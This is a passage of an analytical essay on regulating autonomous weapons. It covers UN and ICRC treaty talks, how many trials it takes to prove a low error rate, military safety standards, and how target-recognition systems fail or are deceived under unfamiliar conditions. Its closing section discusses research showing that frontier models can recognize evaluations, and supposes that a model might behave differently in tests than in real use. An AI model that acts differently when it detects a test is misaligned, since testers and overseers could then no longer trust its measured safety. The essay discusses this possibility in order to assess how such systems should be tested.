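The reasons for this ban are less absolute than the ban. Some are moral: *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the ICRC's current president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line". But the working paper from the same month relies mainly on practical risks. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded and surrendering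 fighters. It also warns that police might use them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them.

A weapon that reliably recognized surrender would weaken the argument about unlawful attacks in battle. That reliability would not stop criminals from acquiring the weapon, and might make it more useful to an abusive police force. The ICRC can also defend an absolute rule on practical grounds, since an inspector can more easily check whether a weapon is built to target people than whether it has met a given error rate.

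The proposed ban fits these practical reasons better than it fits the dignity argument. It would not stop a drone from choosing to attack a tank with four people inside, although they too would die by a machine's choice. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars, because other objects can change status before the weapon arrives. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but is back in civilian use when the strike comes. Testers can therefore learn a good deal about whether a drone will attack lawful targets by checking that it recognizes tanks, but very little by checking that it recognizes buses. Earlier drafts limited targets to objects that are military by nature, but by August the draft had dropped that limit and had no ban on targeting people.

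### The UN talks

In 2023, Guterres and the ICRC asked for a treaty by 2026. In September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down. On October 29, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to start negotiating an instrument. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

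The vote overstates support for a treaty because an "instrument" need not be binding. The count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is a better measure. However, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) more cautiously describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

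The table gives the main positions before the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16. It draws on *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Løvold, The Straits Times and Le Poidevin, 2026).

| States | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding protocol, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027 |
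| United States | Five more years of talks, toward a non-binding agreement |
| Russia, Israel | No binding rules, because existing law is sufficient |
| India, Turkey | Guidelines rather than a treaty |
| Britain, France, Germany | Negotiations on an instrument that might or might not be binding |

China is harder to place because its 2022 working paper proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, operate with no human involvement, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so the ban would barely constrain China.

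The conference began with a Peruvian ambassador's proposal for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. All 128 parties had to agree. Løvold describes how the text shrank during the last night. At about two in the morning on November 21, it still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30.

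The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. According to Jurist, they won't decide whether it is binding until the drafting ends. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that the result was disappointing "but could have been much worse" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

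The deleted phrase would have covered both of the Red Cross's bans. The experts can still write the bans into the new draft, but any of the 128 parties can block the draft. Some observers would rather start a separate process outside the CCW, where Russia and the United States would have no veto but could refuse to join.

If the experts produce only voluntary guidelines in 2028, those could arguably count as the internationally agreed framework that Heyns required before his moratorium could be lifted. A state that had adopted the moratorium in 2013 could then lift it without anyone having shown that the weapons can tell a soldier from a civilian.

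## How much testing would prove a low error rate

Whoever sets a limit on wrongful engagements must also know how many trials would show that a weapon stays below it. In each trial of the drone that hunts armored vehicles, the drone searches an area containing civilian vehicles and perhaps a tank, and the testers record any wrongful engagement.

If the drone's true chance of a wrongful engagement per trial is p, its chance of getting through one trial cleanly is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n independent trials cleanly is (1 − p)^n. Even a poor drone can be lucky, so the testers ask how poor it could be and still have a 1-in-20 chance of a clean record:

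(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The p that solves this equation is the 95% confidence bound. Solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p.

| Bound to prove | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the clean series at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | 15 days |
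| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 4 years |

In the earlier example, the drone attacked three farm trucks in 300 trials. Its observed error rate is 1%, but the upper bound on its true error rate is about 2.6%.

Testers have to choose the length of the test before they start. If they plan 2,995 trials with no failures allowed, but extend the series to 4,700 when one occurs, a drone whose true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. A maker who could repeat the 2,995-trial test 14 times and report only the best result would have a better than even chance of passing with that drone.

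The test would also often reject good weapons. A drone with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer to the maker but costs more.

### When clean trials prove less

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 passes at each of 100 sites. If the drone either always errs at a given site or never does, the testers have only 100 independent results, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.1%. Usually the results at one site are only partly correlated. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per site and r is the correlation between them. With 30 passes per site and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 440 independent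 ones, and the bound is about 0.7%.

The trials also have to resemble the weapon's actual use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warns that test results predict reliability in service only if the test cases are statistically representative of it. If 2,695 of the clean trials took place in open desert and 300 in a town, the record supports a bound of 1 in 1,000 for that mixture, but just 1 in 100 for a drone that will fly only over towns.

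Software updates cause a different problem, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure. If the test requires 150 days without a failure and engineers change the software every month, no version can finish it.

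Even a very large test can miss a fault shared by every copy. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 drones, a flaw appeared only in a certain light, which occurred one day in 100. Testers who fly for 30 days have a 74% chance of never meeting that light, whether they fly one drone or all 1,000. To show that such light occurs less often than one day in 100, they would need 299 days without a failure, and adding drones would not reduce that number.

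### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

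Fixing faults as they are found doesn't make testing a practical way to prove a low error rate, because the common faults surface early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also show that if all we know about a program is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, we should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing.

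Those papers concern failure rates thousands or millions of times lower than anyone has proposed for target selection, so they don't show that testing a weapon is hopeless. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 per attack would take months of trials, which a large defense program could manage. Testing would become difficult if a government required a rate below 1 in a million, or proof that the weapon makes fewer errors than people.

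*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than that, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than people's, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the corresponding distances are shorter, at 3.9 million and 161 million miles.

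The same formula applies to Arkin's proposal that a weapon should outperform soldiers. If crews wrongly attack in 1% of trials and the drone in 0.8%, testers need about 12,400 trials to show that the drone is better. Even that number is enough only if the crews' error rate is known exactly, and nobody has measured it.

### What driverless cars have shown since

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before release. In the ten years since, Waymo has gathered much of the missing evidence by carrying passengers. By its own figures, its cars had driven about 271 million miles with no one at the wheel through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three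 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A count of three is statistically uncertain, but even its 95% upper bound, just under eight crashes, would be a reduction of about 87%.

The data cannot yet show whether the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate in the RAND study, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to only about three deaths, which is too few for a useful comparison. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, while the national rate covers every kind of road.

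Putting the cars into service produced this evidence much faster than testing could have. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million more in the next three months. RAND's hypothetical test fleet would drive less than half that in a year.

However, an excellent average did not rule out faults shared by many cars. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after three had entered construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. The state called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).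 Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. Its two recalls that month covered all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo said that by November 17, 2025, it had fully deployed a software update to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. A year later, federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The update may still have helped, since the fleet was growing and people may have been watching more closely. But a regulator who had accepted the update as proof of a fix would have stopped investigating too soon.

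### Why weapons will not produce similar data

A car crash in Phoenix leaves wreckage, witnesses, an insurance claim and usually a police report, and Waymo knows exactly how far its cars drove. A drone strike behind enemy lines may leave none of these records. The drone destroys itself, and its recordings are lost with it if jamming has cut its link.

It is just as hard to establish how many times the drones could have made an error. A military would have to record every civilian vehicle that its drones examined and left alone, as well as every attack. It would have reason to keep these records secret, since an enemy could learn from them what the drones fail to recognize.

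Regulators let driverless cars operate in a few cities at first, before the proof of their safety was complete, and could withdraw permission for freeways without stopping the cars elsewhere. A government could take the same approach with weapons. It could start with drones that identify targets and record what they would have attacked, while a person still decides whether to attack. The recordings would supply real scenes without anyone dying from the machine's errors, although someone would still have to find out what each vehicle was.

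### What MIL-STD-882E requires

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E, sets out the US military's general method for grading such risks. The method combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability. Any accident that could kill falls into the top severity category, "catastrophic". The table gives the risk levels for that category. Its probability ranges are examples from an appendix to the standard, and the last column applies the zero-failure formula to the upper end of each range.

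| Probability level | Example range | Risk level if someone could die | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | None |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | 29 |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | 299 |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | 2,995 |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1 million | Medium | About 3 million |

These categories are too coarse to decide when to lift the restriction. "Remote" covers a thousandfold range of error rates, and a strike that killed one driver would get the same severity rating as the one on the Minab school. The probability rating also depends on what engineers count, which can be missile firings, flight hours or miles. If they count vehicles, a drone that wrongly attacks one in 2,000 of the civilian vehicles it examines has a "remote" error rate. If it examines 100 of them per flight and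 they count flights, it makes a mistake on about one flight in 20, which is "probable". Programs have to document their numerical definitions, but they can still choose ones that make a system look safer.

The standard also doesn't specify which risks are too high. It defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". An official can accept even a High risk if a representative of the future users formally agrees.

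According to the standard, the probability that a software function will fail "cannot be based on historical data", so engineers assess software separately, by combining the severity of a failure with how much control the software has. Software is "autonomous" if nothing can reliably detect its error and intervene in time. If a failure could kill, engineers have to analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code of autonomous software, and carry out in-depth safety testing. They have to do the same for software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene. They may leave out the code analysis if someone or something else has to complete the software's command and there are redundant safeguards.

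The extra rigor for lethal autonomous software therefore consists mainly of reading its code. This is valuable for a conventional program, such as one that arms a warhead, but reveals much less about image recognition. What the system recognizes depends on millions of numbers set during training, and an engineer can't tell by reading them whether it will mistake a tractor for a tank. A program manager can also skip the required work if the appropriate authority formally accepts a High risk.

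A September 2023 amendment to MIL-STD-882E defined civilian harm and added reducing it to the requirements a program may have to meet. The changes listed by Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, do not include a maximum rate. By October 2024, a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering a new edition, according to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*.

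### A limit per attack or per campaign

A threshold could also be based on the total harm that people are prepared to risk. Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Littlewood and Strigini translate into about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A legislator can understand and debate that more easily than an hourly rate. Littlewood and Strigini add that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophistication that makes a system harder to verify may also protect it from the enemy. That reasoning justifies risk to a pilot better than risk to civilians on the ground, whom the sophistication does not protect.

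If each wrongful attack kills four people on average, limiting wrongful attacks to one per 1,000 attacks leads to very different results from limiting expected deaths to ten per campaign.

| | Small campaign | Large campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 500 | 20,000 |
| Expected wrongful deaths at 1 error per 1,000 attacks | 2 | 80 |
| Error rate that would keep expected deaths to 10 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 8,000 |
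| Clean trials needed to prove that rate | 598 | 23,965 |

The limit per attack is simpler to test, but it allows deaths to grow with the number of attacks. The limit per campaign prevents this but requires a forecast of how many attacks there will be. A government could avoid relying on the forecast by approving a weapon for a fixed number of attacks and requiring further evidence before it approves more.

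A campaign limit would also allow an error-prone weapon in a small war, and a commander might treat ten deaths as an allowance. It is probably best to set both limits and apply the stricter one. Each attack would still have to meet the law's requirements. Governments may resist publishing an expected number of wrongful deaths, but any error rate they accept implies one once they know how many attacks they plan.

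### Fewer live trials

Almost 24,000 live trials would take more than three years at 20 a day, so developers have good reason to look for substitutes. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, among other methods, but expect uncertainty to remain. Target recognition suits fast testing better than flight control does. A computer that takes a tenth of a second to judge a recorded scene could judge 23,965 in 40 minutes. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can work for systems that make decisions slowly, but point out that testers must also determine whether each answer was correct.

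Simulation is better for finding failures than for proving that there are none. Unlike recordings, simulated scenes respond to what the drone does, and they can include dangerous situations. But the simulator can be wrong, and checking it takes many live trials, just as testing the drone directly does. The drone's real error rate can be no higher than its error rate in simulation plus the share of cases where it succeeds in simulation but fails in reality. To show that this share is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 live trials in which no such case occurred.

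It can also help testers decide where to run their live trials. Suppose simulation and engineering knowledge show that the drone errs only in smoke, which it meets in 5% of its searches. An error rate of 2% in smoke would then mean an overall rate of 1 in 1,000, and 149 clean trials in smoke would be enough to prove it. But this depends on the assumption that the drone never errs in clear air. If testers had to prove that too, they would again need thousands of trials.

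Developers might instead install two separately built recognition programs and let the drone attack only when both agree. If each misidentifies 1% of civilian vehicles and their errors are independent, both will misidentify only 1 in 10,000. In practice, programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder for everyone. Suppose one civilian vehicle in 50 is hard to identify, and each program independently gets half of those wrong and none of the others. Each still has an error rate of 1%, but both will misidentify 1 in 200 vehicles, which is 50 times the rate expected if all their errors were independent.

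Earlier experience can also count as evidence. If a new drone differs only slightly from one with 2,000 clean trials, ignoring those trials seems wasteful. Bayesian statistics can combine them with new tests, but the result depends on the starting belief, and a manufacturer has an interest in choosing an optimistic one. A good track record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a company's last five products all met their reliability targets, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for an observer with no other information gives a 14% chance that the next will miss its target. They also found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so testers have no agreed way to decide how many of the old drone's 2,000 trials should count toward the new one.

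## Whether results carry over to conditions that were not tested

If the drone that hunts armored vehicles completes 3,000 trials over a summer desert without an error, those trials still put no bound on its error rate in a snow-covered village. An army can't be sure where it will fight next, so its weapons will probably face out-of-distribution conditions, which are conditions that differ from those in which they were trained and tested.

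### What an image-recognition program learns

Engineers train an image-recognition program by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a set of pictures. The program can use any pattern that separates the labels. If most of the tanks in the pictures stand in mud and most of the trucks stand on asphalt, it can score well by detecting mud. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because most of the tanks in those pictures stand in mud too.

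Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect in radar images. A modern network correctly identified 99.1% of the vehicles in a standard set of images covering ten military vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained the network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. It still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

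A newer collection, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scenery. In one of its official tests, a program is trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on vehicles in a city, a factory site and woodland. The table gives Shaya's results for that test, in which guessing would score 2.5%.

| What the network saw | New images, familiar scenery | New images, new scenery |
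|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and a small area around it | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding most of the background improved accuracy in new scenery, so the background had been causing some of the errors. But accuracy was still only 30.8%, so the background can't explain most of the drop. Buildings and trees also change how the vehicle itself appears on radar by blocking some reflections and adding others. The best of the ten methods that the collection's creators tried on the same test reached 33.6%.

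These figures show that a score of almost 97% can be a poor guide to performance a few kilometers away. They are not error rates for a weapon, though. Telling 40 civilian vehicle models apart is harder than telling a tank from a truck, and confusing two kinds of sedan would do no harm if the drone attacked neither.

It is also hard to predict which changes in conditions will lower a program's score. In *ATRNet-STAR*, the best program still scored 89.2% when the radar switched to a different frequency band. But no program scored above 21.3% when it was trained on images taken at 15 degrees below the horizontal and tested on images taken at 60 degrees.

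Detection with ordinary cameras can also change unexpectedly with conditions. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three programs that find people in pictures from search-and-rescue drones. On one set of pictures, simulated rain reduced the programs' detections by at most 11%, but in simulated dim dusk none of them found anyone. Simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast by nearly the same amount, yet one program found 39% of the people through smoke and 6% through dust. In 300 real night photographs showing 759 people, there were only two detections. Vinaykumar and Kamasani are high-school students, and they have published their code so that others can repeat the tests. A military drone might avoid the worst of these failures by using a thermal camera, but that camera would need its own tests.

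Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that such failures are silent, because when the program misses people in a picture, the operator sees the same result as for an empty field. If a drone uses such a program to check for civilians near a tank, it could find none near any tank in the dark, even when civilians are there.

A test in familiar conditions can also lead a government to choose the wrong product. *SULAND v2* (2026), a comparison of programs that detect landmines on the ground, found that their ranking changed when the location, terrain or lighting did, and that larger models were not consistently more robust to these changes. The drone that does best in a desert trial might therefore do worse than its competitors in a forest.

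### The Air Force trial

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when the sensor viewed the scene at a slant and there was only one surface-to-surface missile to find. When it then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly above, its accuracy fell to about 25%, but it reported about 90% confidence in its answers.

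If the program reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, about 100 should be wrong, but at 25% accuracy 750 are. A rule that let a drone attack only when its confidence exceeded 80% would have blocked few of these errors, because the program also reported high confidence in its wrong answers.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, the engineer who wants a moratorium on generative AI in weapons, told Defense One that programs become brittle when too many of their training images come from one vantage point. Developers of driverless cars can film more streets, but the Air Force can't easily photograph an enemy's missiles from every side. Some developers use artificial images in place of the missing photographs.

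Shaya's experiments support this diagnosis. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57% when the closest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. A wider mix of training angles did not help unless it included one closer to the test angle.

There is little public evidence about the trial. Simpson did not name the program or say how many images were used, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles to find all changed at once. Air Force Times has since described the 25% as a result "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The trial is good evidence that a program's confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls sharply, but it does not show how often this happens.

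### The Patriot in 2003

Systems that follow rules written by engineers, rather than learning from examples, can fail in this way too. The US Army's Patriot air defense system ran largely on such rules. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

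The Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The task force counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage. The Patriot would have met an exit criterion that counted only missiles stopped.

The Army had prepared the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew has little time to think. The system was therefore largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust its software. In Iraq, however, nine missiles arrived over 30 days while allied aircraft flew 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every missile.

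The Patriot's error rate depends on what is counted. Hitting two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,000. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of engagements that hit friendly forces at 18%, which matches two aircraft in eleven engagements, and called it unacceptable. Enemy missiles were so rare that even very rare mistakes made up a large share of what the Patriot fired at.

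The task force blamed two other weaknesses. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves performed very poorly, and communication between air defense systems was so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The identification problem had already appeared in many training exercises, so the military had evidence of it but did not act on it.

### An enemy who looks for the weakness

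An enemy who discovers a drone's weakness can create the conditions that trigger it as often as possible. Changes in terrain or weather can also cause many errors, but how often they occur doesn't depend on how well the drone handles them.

Suppose a drone fails to detect tanks covered in a certain kind of netting, and the netting appears in one of every 1,000 test scenes. The failure will barely affect the drone's test score, but an enemy who discovers it may put that netting on every tank. A low average error rate therefore doesn't show that the drone can withstand deception, because the average depends on how often each condition occurs, and the enemy can change that.

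Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* tells the best-known story about whether results carry over to new conditions. It concerns a system designed to detect people, which came from Squad X, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. In Business Insider's retelling, engineers spent six days improving the system with a team of marines, who then made up a game to test it. Eight of them put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another walked up carrying branches from a fir tree. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) says the marines approached undetected, though it gives the distance as 300 yards.

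All of these accounts come from one book, and none reports how often the system worked normally. Engineers could presumably have added somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the marines needed only a day to think of these tricks and would probably have thought of others. The marines had spent almost a week with the system, but an enemy could learn as much by capturing a drone or watching many attacks.

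The marines made the system miss people, an error that in a weapon would mostly protect the enemy. An enemy can also cause wrongful strikes, for example by making civilian trucks look like missile launchers to provoke an attack and publicize it. Human pilots fall for decoys too, but if 1,000 drones run the same software, a decoy that fools one is likely to fool the rest.

Some deception also works in more places than its designers tried. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage designed to defeat vehicle-detection programs still worked in other locations, seasons and weather. The tests used edited images, so they are weaker evidence than a trial with painted vehicles, but they suggest that flying the drone somewhere else would not stop the camouflage from working.

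### Evidence that the problem is shrinking

Newer models perform much better under some kinds of change. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions that were unlikely to occur in the models' training images, such as cutting a photograph into bent vertical lines. It tested 58 models, and 19 people classified distorted photographs in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, whereas people had been far ahead in such tests a few years earlier.

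A learned system therefore need not fail whenever conditions change. But the study used 16 everyday categories, including dogs, chairs and boats, and nobody was trying to deceive the models. Many of the best models are also much larger than the programs that run aboard a cheap drone. The models often made mistakes on different pictures from the people, so an officer could not safely predict a drone's errors from which scenes he finds difficult himself.

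### Recognizing the unfamiliar and holding fire

One remedy is to keep the weapon from firing when its input is unfamiliar. Engineers add a detector that scores how closely each image resembles the training data, and the weapon attacks only if the score passes a threshold.

Nobody can build a detector that recognizes unfamiliar inputs in every situation. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible in general if they can overlap with familiar ones. For example, from far enough away, a new model of ambulance and a familiar army truck may produce the same few pixels, and then no rule can tell them apart.

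Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. The detector learns only from familiar examples, and any finite number of them is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the familiar and the unfamiliar. Learning becomes possible if there is a minimum distance between the two, but nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough unless there is also a limit on how much the familiar examples can differ from one another.

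These results concern the worst case and don't prove that a particular detector will fail on a particular battlefield. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should expect to need different methods for different situations. For an exit criterion, a detector's success in one setting is therefore not enough to approve it for another.

Practical results follow the same pattern. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested many detectors of unfamiliar pictures, each set to accept 95% of familiar ones. With one strong model, the best detector wrongly accepted only 1.2% of pictures in a collection of unfamiliar plants. But every detector tested accepted more than half of 655 pictures of things that closely resembled the familiar categories and that people had previously mislabeled as belonging to them.

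For civilians, it matters most that a drone holds fire on lookalikes, such as a civilian truck with the outline of a military one. Holding fire on a camel is less useful. A drone that accepts a picture of the truck as familiar might still label it as civilian and not attack. But Shaya found that when a few vehicle types had no training images from the test angle and the others did, the network recognized those few only 9% of the time and mostly labeled them as the other types.

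Rozumnyi and colleagues also gave the models the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. The best model then classified only 6% of those objects as familiar. So the models could distinguish unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, but only if someone had listed the unfamiliar ones beforehand. An army can and should list the civilian trucks it knows about, but the list won't include a vehicle that a local mechanic built last month.

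*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic criticism. Common detectors treat an image as unfamiliar if the program is uncertain about it, or if its features are far from those of the training images. Neither test measures unfamiliarity itself. A program can be uncertain about a familiar tank half hidden by smoke, and the Air Force program was confident about images unlike its training data. Larger models and more data did not remove this mismatch.

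Developers' own figures for these detectors can also mislead. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how often a detector ranked an unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. On one benchmark, a detector scored 94.5% when its designers had tuned it on other pictures from the same unfamiliar source. When that source was left out of the tuning, the score fell to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a simple formula with no tuning. The detector had mostly learned to recognize that source. A developer who tunes a drone on the army's stock of decoys could get a similarly inflated score.

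Holding fire can also be dangerous. A commander can usually send something else if the drone doesn't attack a tank, but people on the ground may die if a Patriot battery fails to fire at a real missile. The threshold therefore has to depend on what the weapon is used for.

### Operating envelopes and jamming

The other remedy is to use the weapon only within its approved operating envelope. For the drone, that might be open desert, in daylight, for 20 minutes after launch. This avoids the need to recognize everything unfamiliar, but a person or a system has to notice when the drone has left the envelope.

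| Condition | How the drone could check it alone | Why the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time since launch | Clock | Rarely fails |
| Location | Satellite navigation, or comparing the ground with stored pictures | Jamming, false signals or damaged landmarks |
| Light, smoke and dust | Camera and light sensor | The limits may be in the wrong place |
| Types of vehicle present | Recognition software | This is the software whose reliability is in doubt |
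| Refugees on a road, or a ceasefire | Usually none | The information is somewhere else |

The last two conditions are the hardest. With a working radio link, headquarters could send the drone an update if refugees started using the road. When the link is jammed, headquarters may know about the refugees but have no way to update the drone or call it back.

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't stay within its intended time and area is already supposed to stop or get input from its operator, but a jammed drone can't contact its operator. If it stops, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, which removes much of the reason for making it autonomous. If it continues, it relies on what its commander knew at launch, which becomes more outdated the longer it operates.

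The best compromise is probably to let the drone continue for a short time within a small area. The commander would have to confirm before launch that conditions were inside the envelope, and the drone would stop when the time ran out, whether or not it had a link. The right time limit depends on how quickly the scene can change. Twenty minutes may be reasonable over empty desert but far too long beside a main road. This would not help with long searches deep behind enemy lines, the missions for which militaries most want autonomy.

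The Patriot batteries were operating outside the conditions they were tested for from the first day. The task force wanted crews to have more oversight and control over the system's major actions, and better links to other air defenses. But the commanders who planned tens of thousands of allied flights were best placed to see the mismatch, so limits on where a weapon may be used have to apply to the people who decide where to send it as well as to the weapon itself.

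An envelope described in ordinary words may also miss differences that affect the software. A network that relies on the background may respond quite differently to sand and gravel, even though both count as "desert". Testers would have to find the boundaries by changing one condition at a time until performance fell.

### Models that recognize a test

Frontier models have the same weakness with unfamiliar images. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that handle both pictures and text, and found they did notably worse when common objects appeared in an unusual form or setting. Unlike a small image-recognition program, frontier models can also use clues in their instructions and data to infer that a situation is a test, and may then behave differently.

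In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The leading models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better at recognizing tests. A model that recognizes a test may not change its behavior, so the result doesn't show that any model would be more careful on a test range than in battle. But testers can't rule out that possibility by assuming that the model is unable to tell the difference.

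If a model behaved differently when it recognized a test, more trials would not help, because sparing every civilian vehicle in 3,000 obvious exercises would show only how it behaves in obvious exercises. A model could also mistake a real attack for a simulation and treat the people in it as imaginary.

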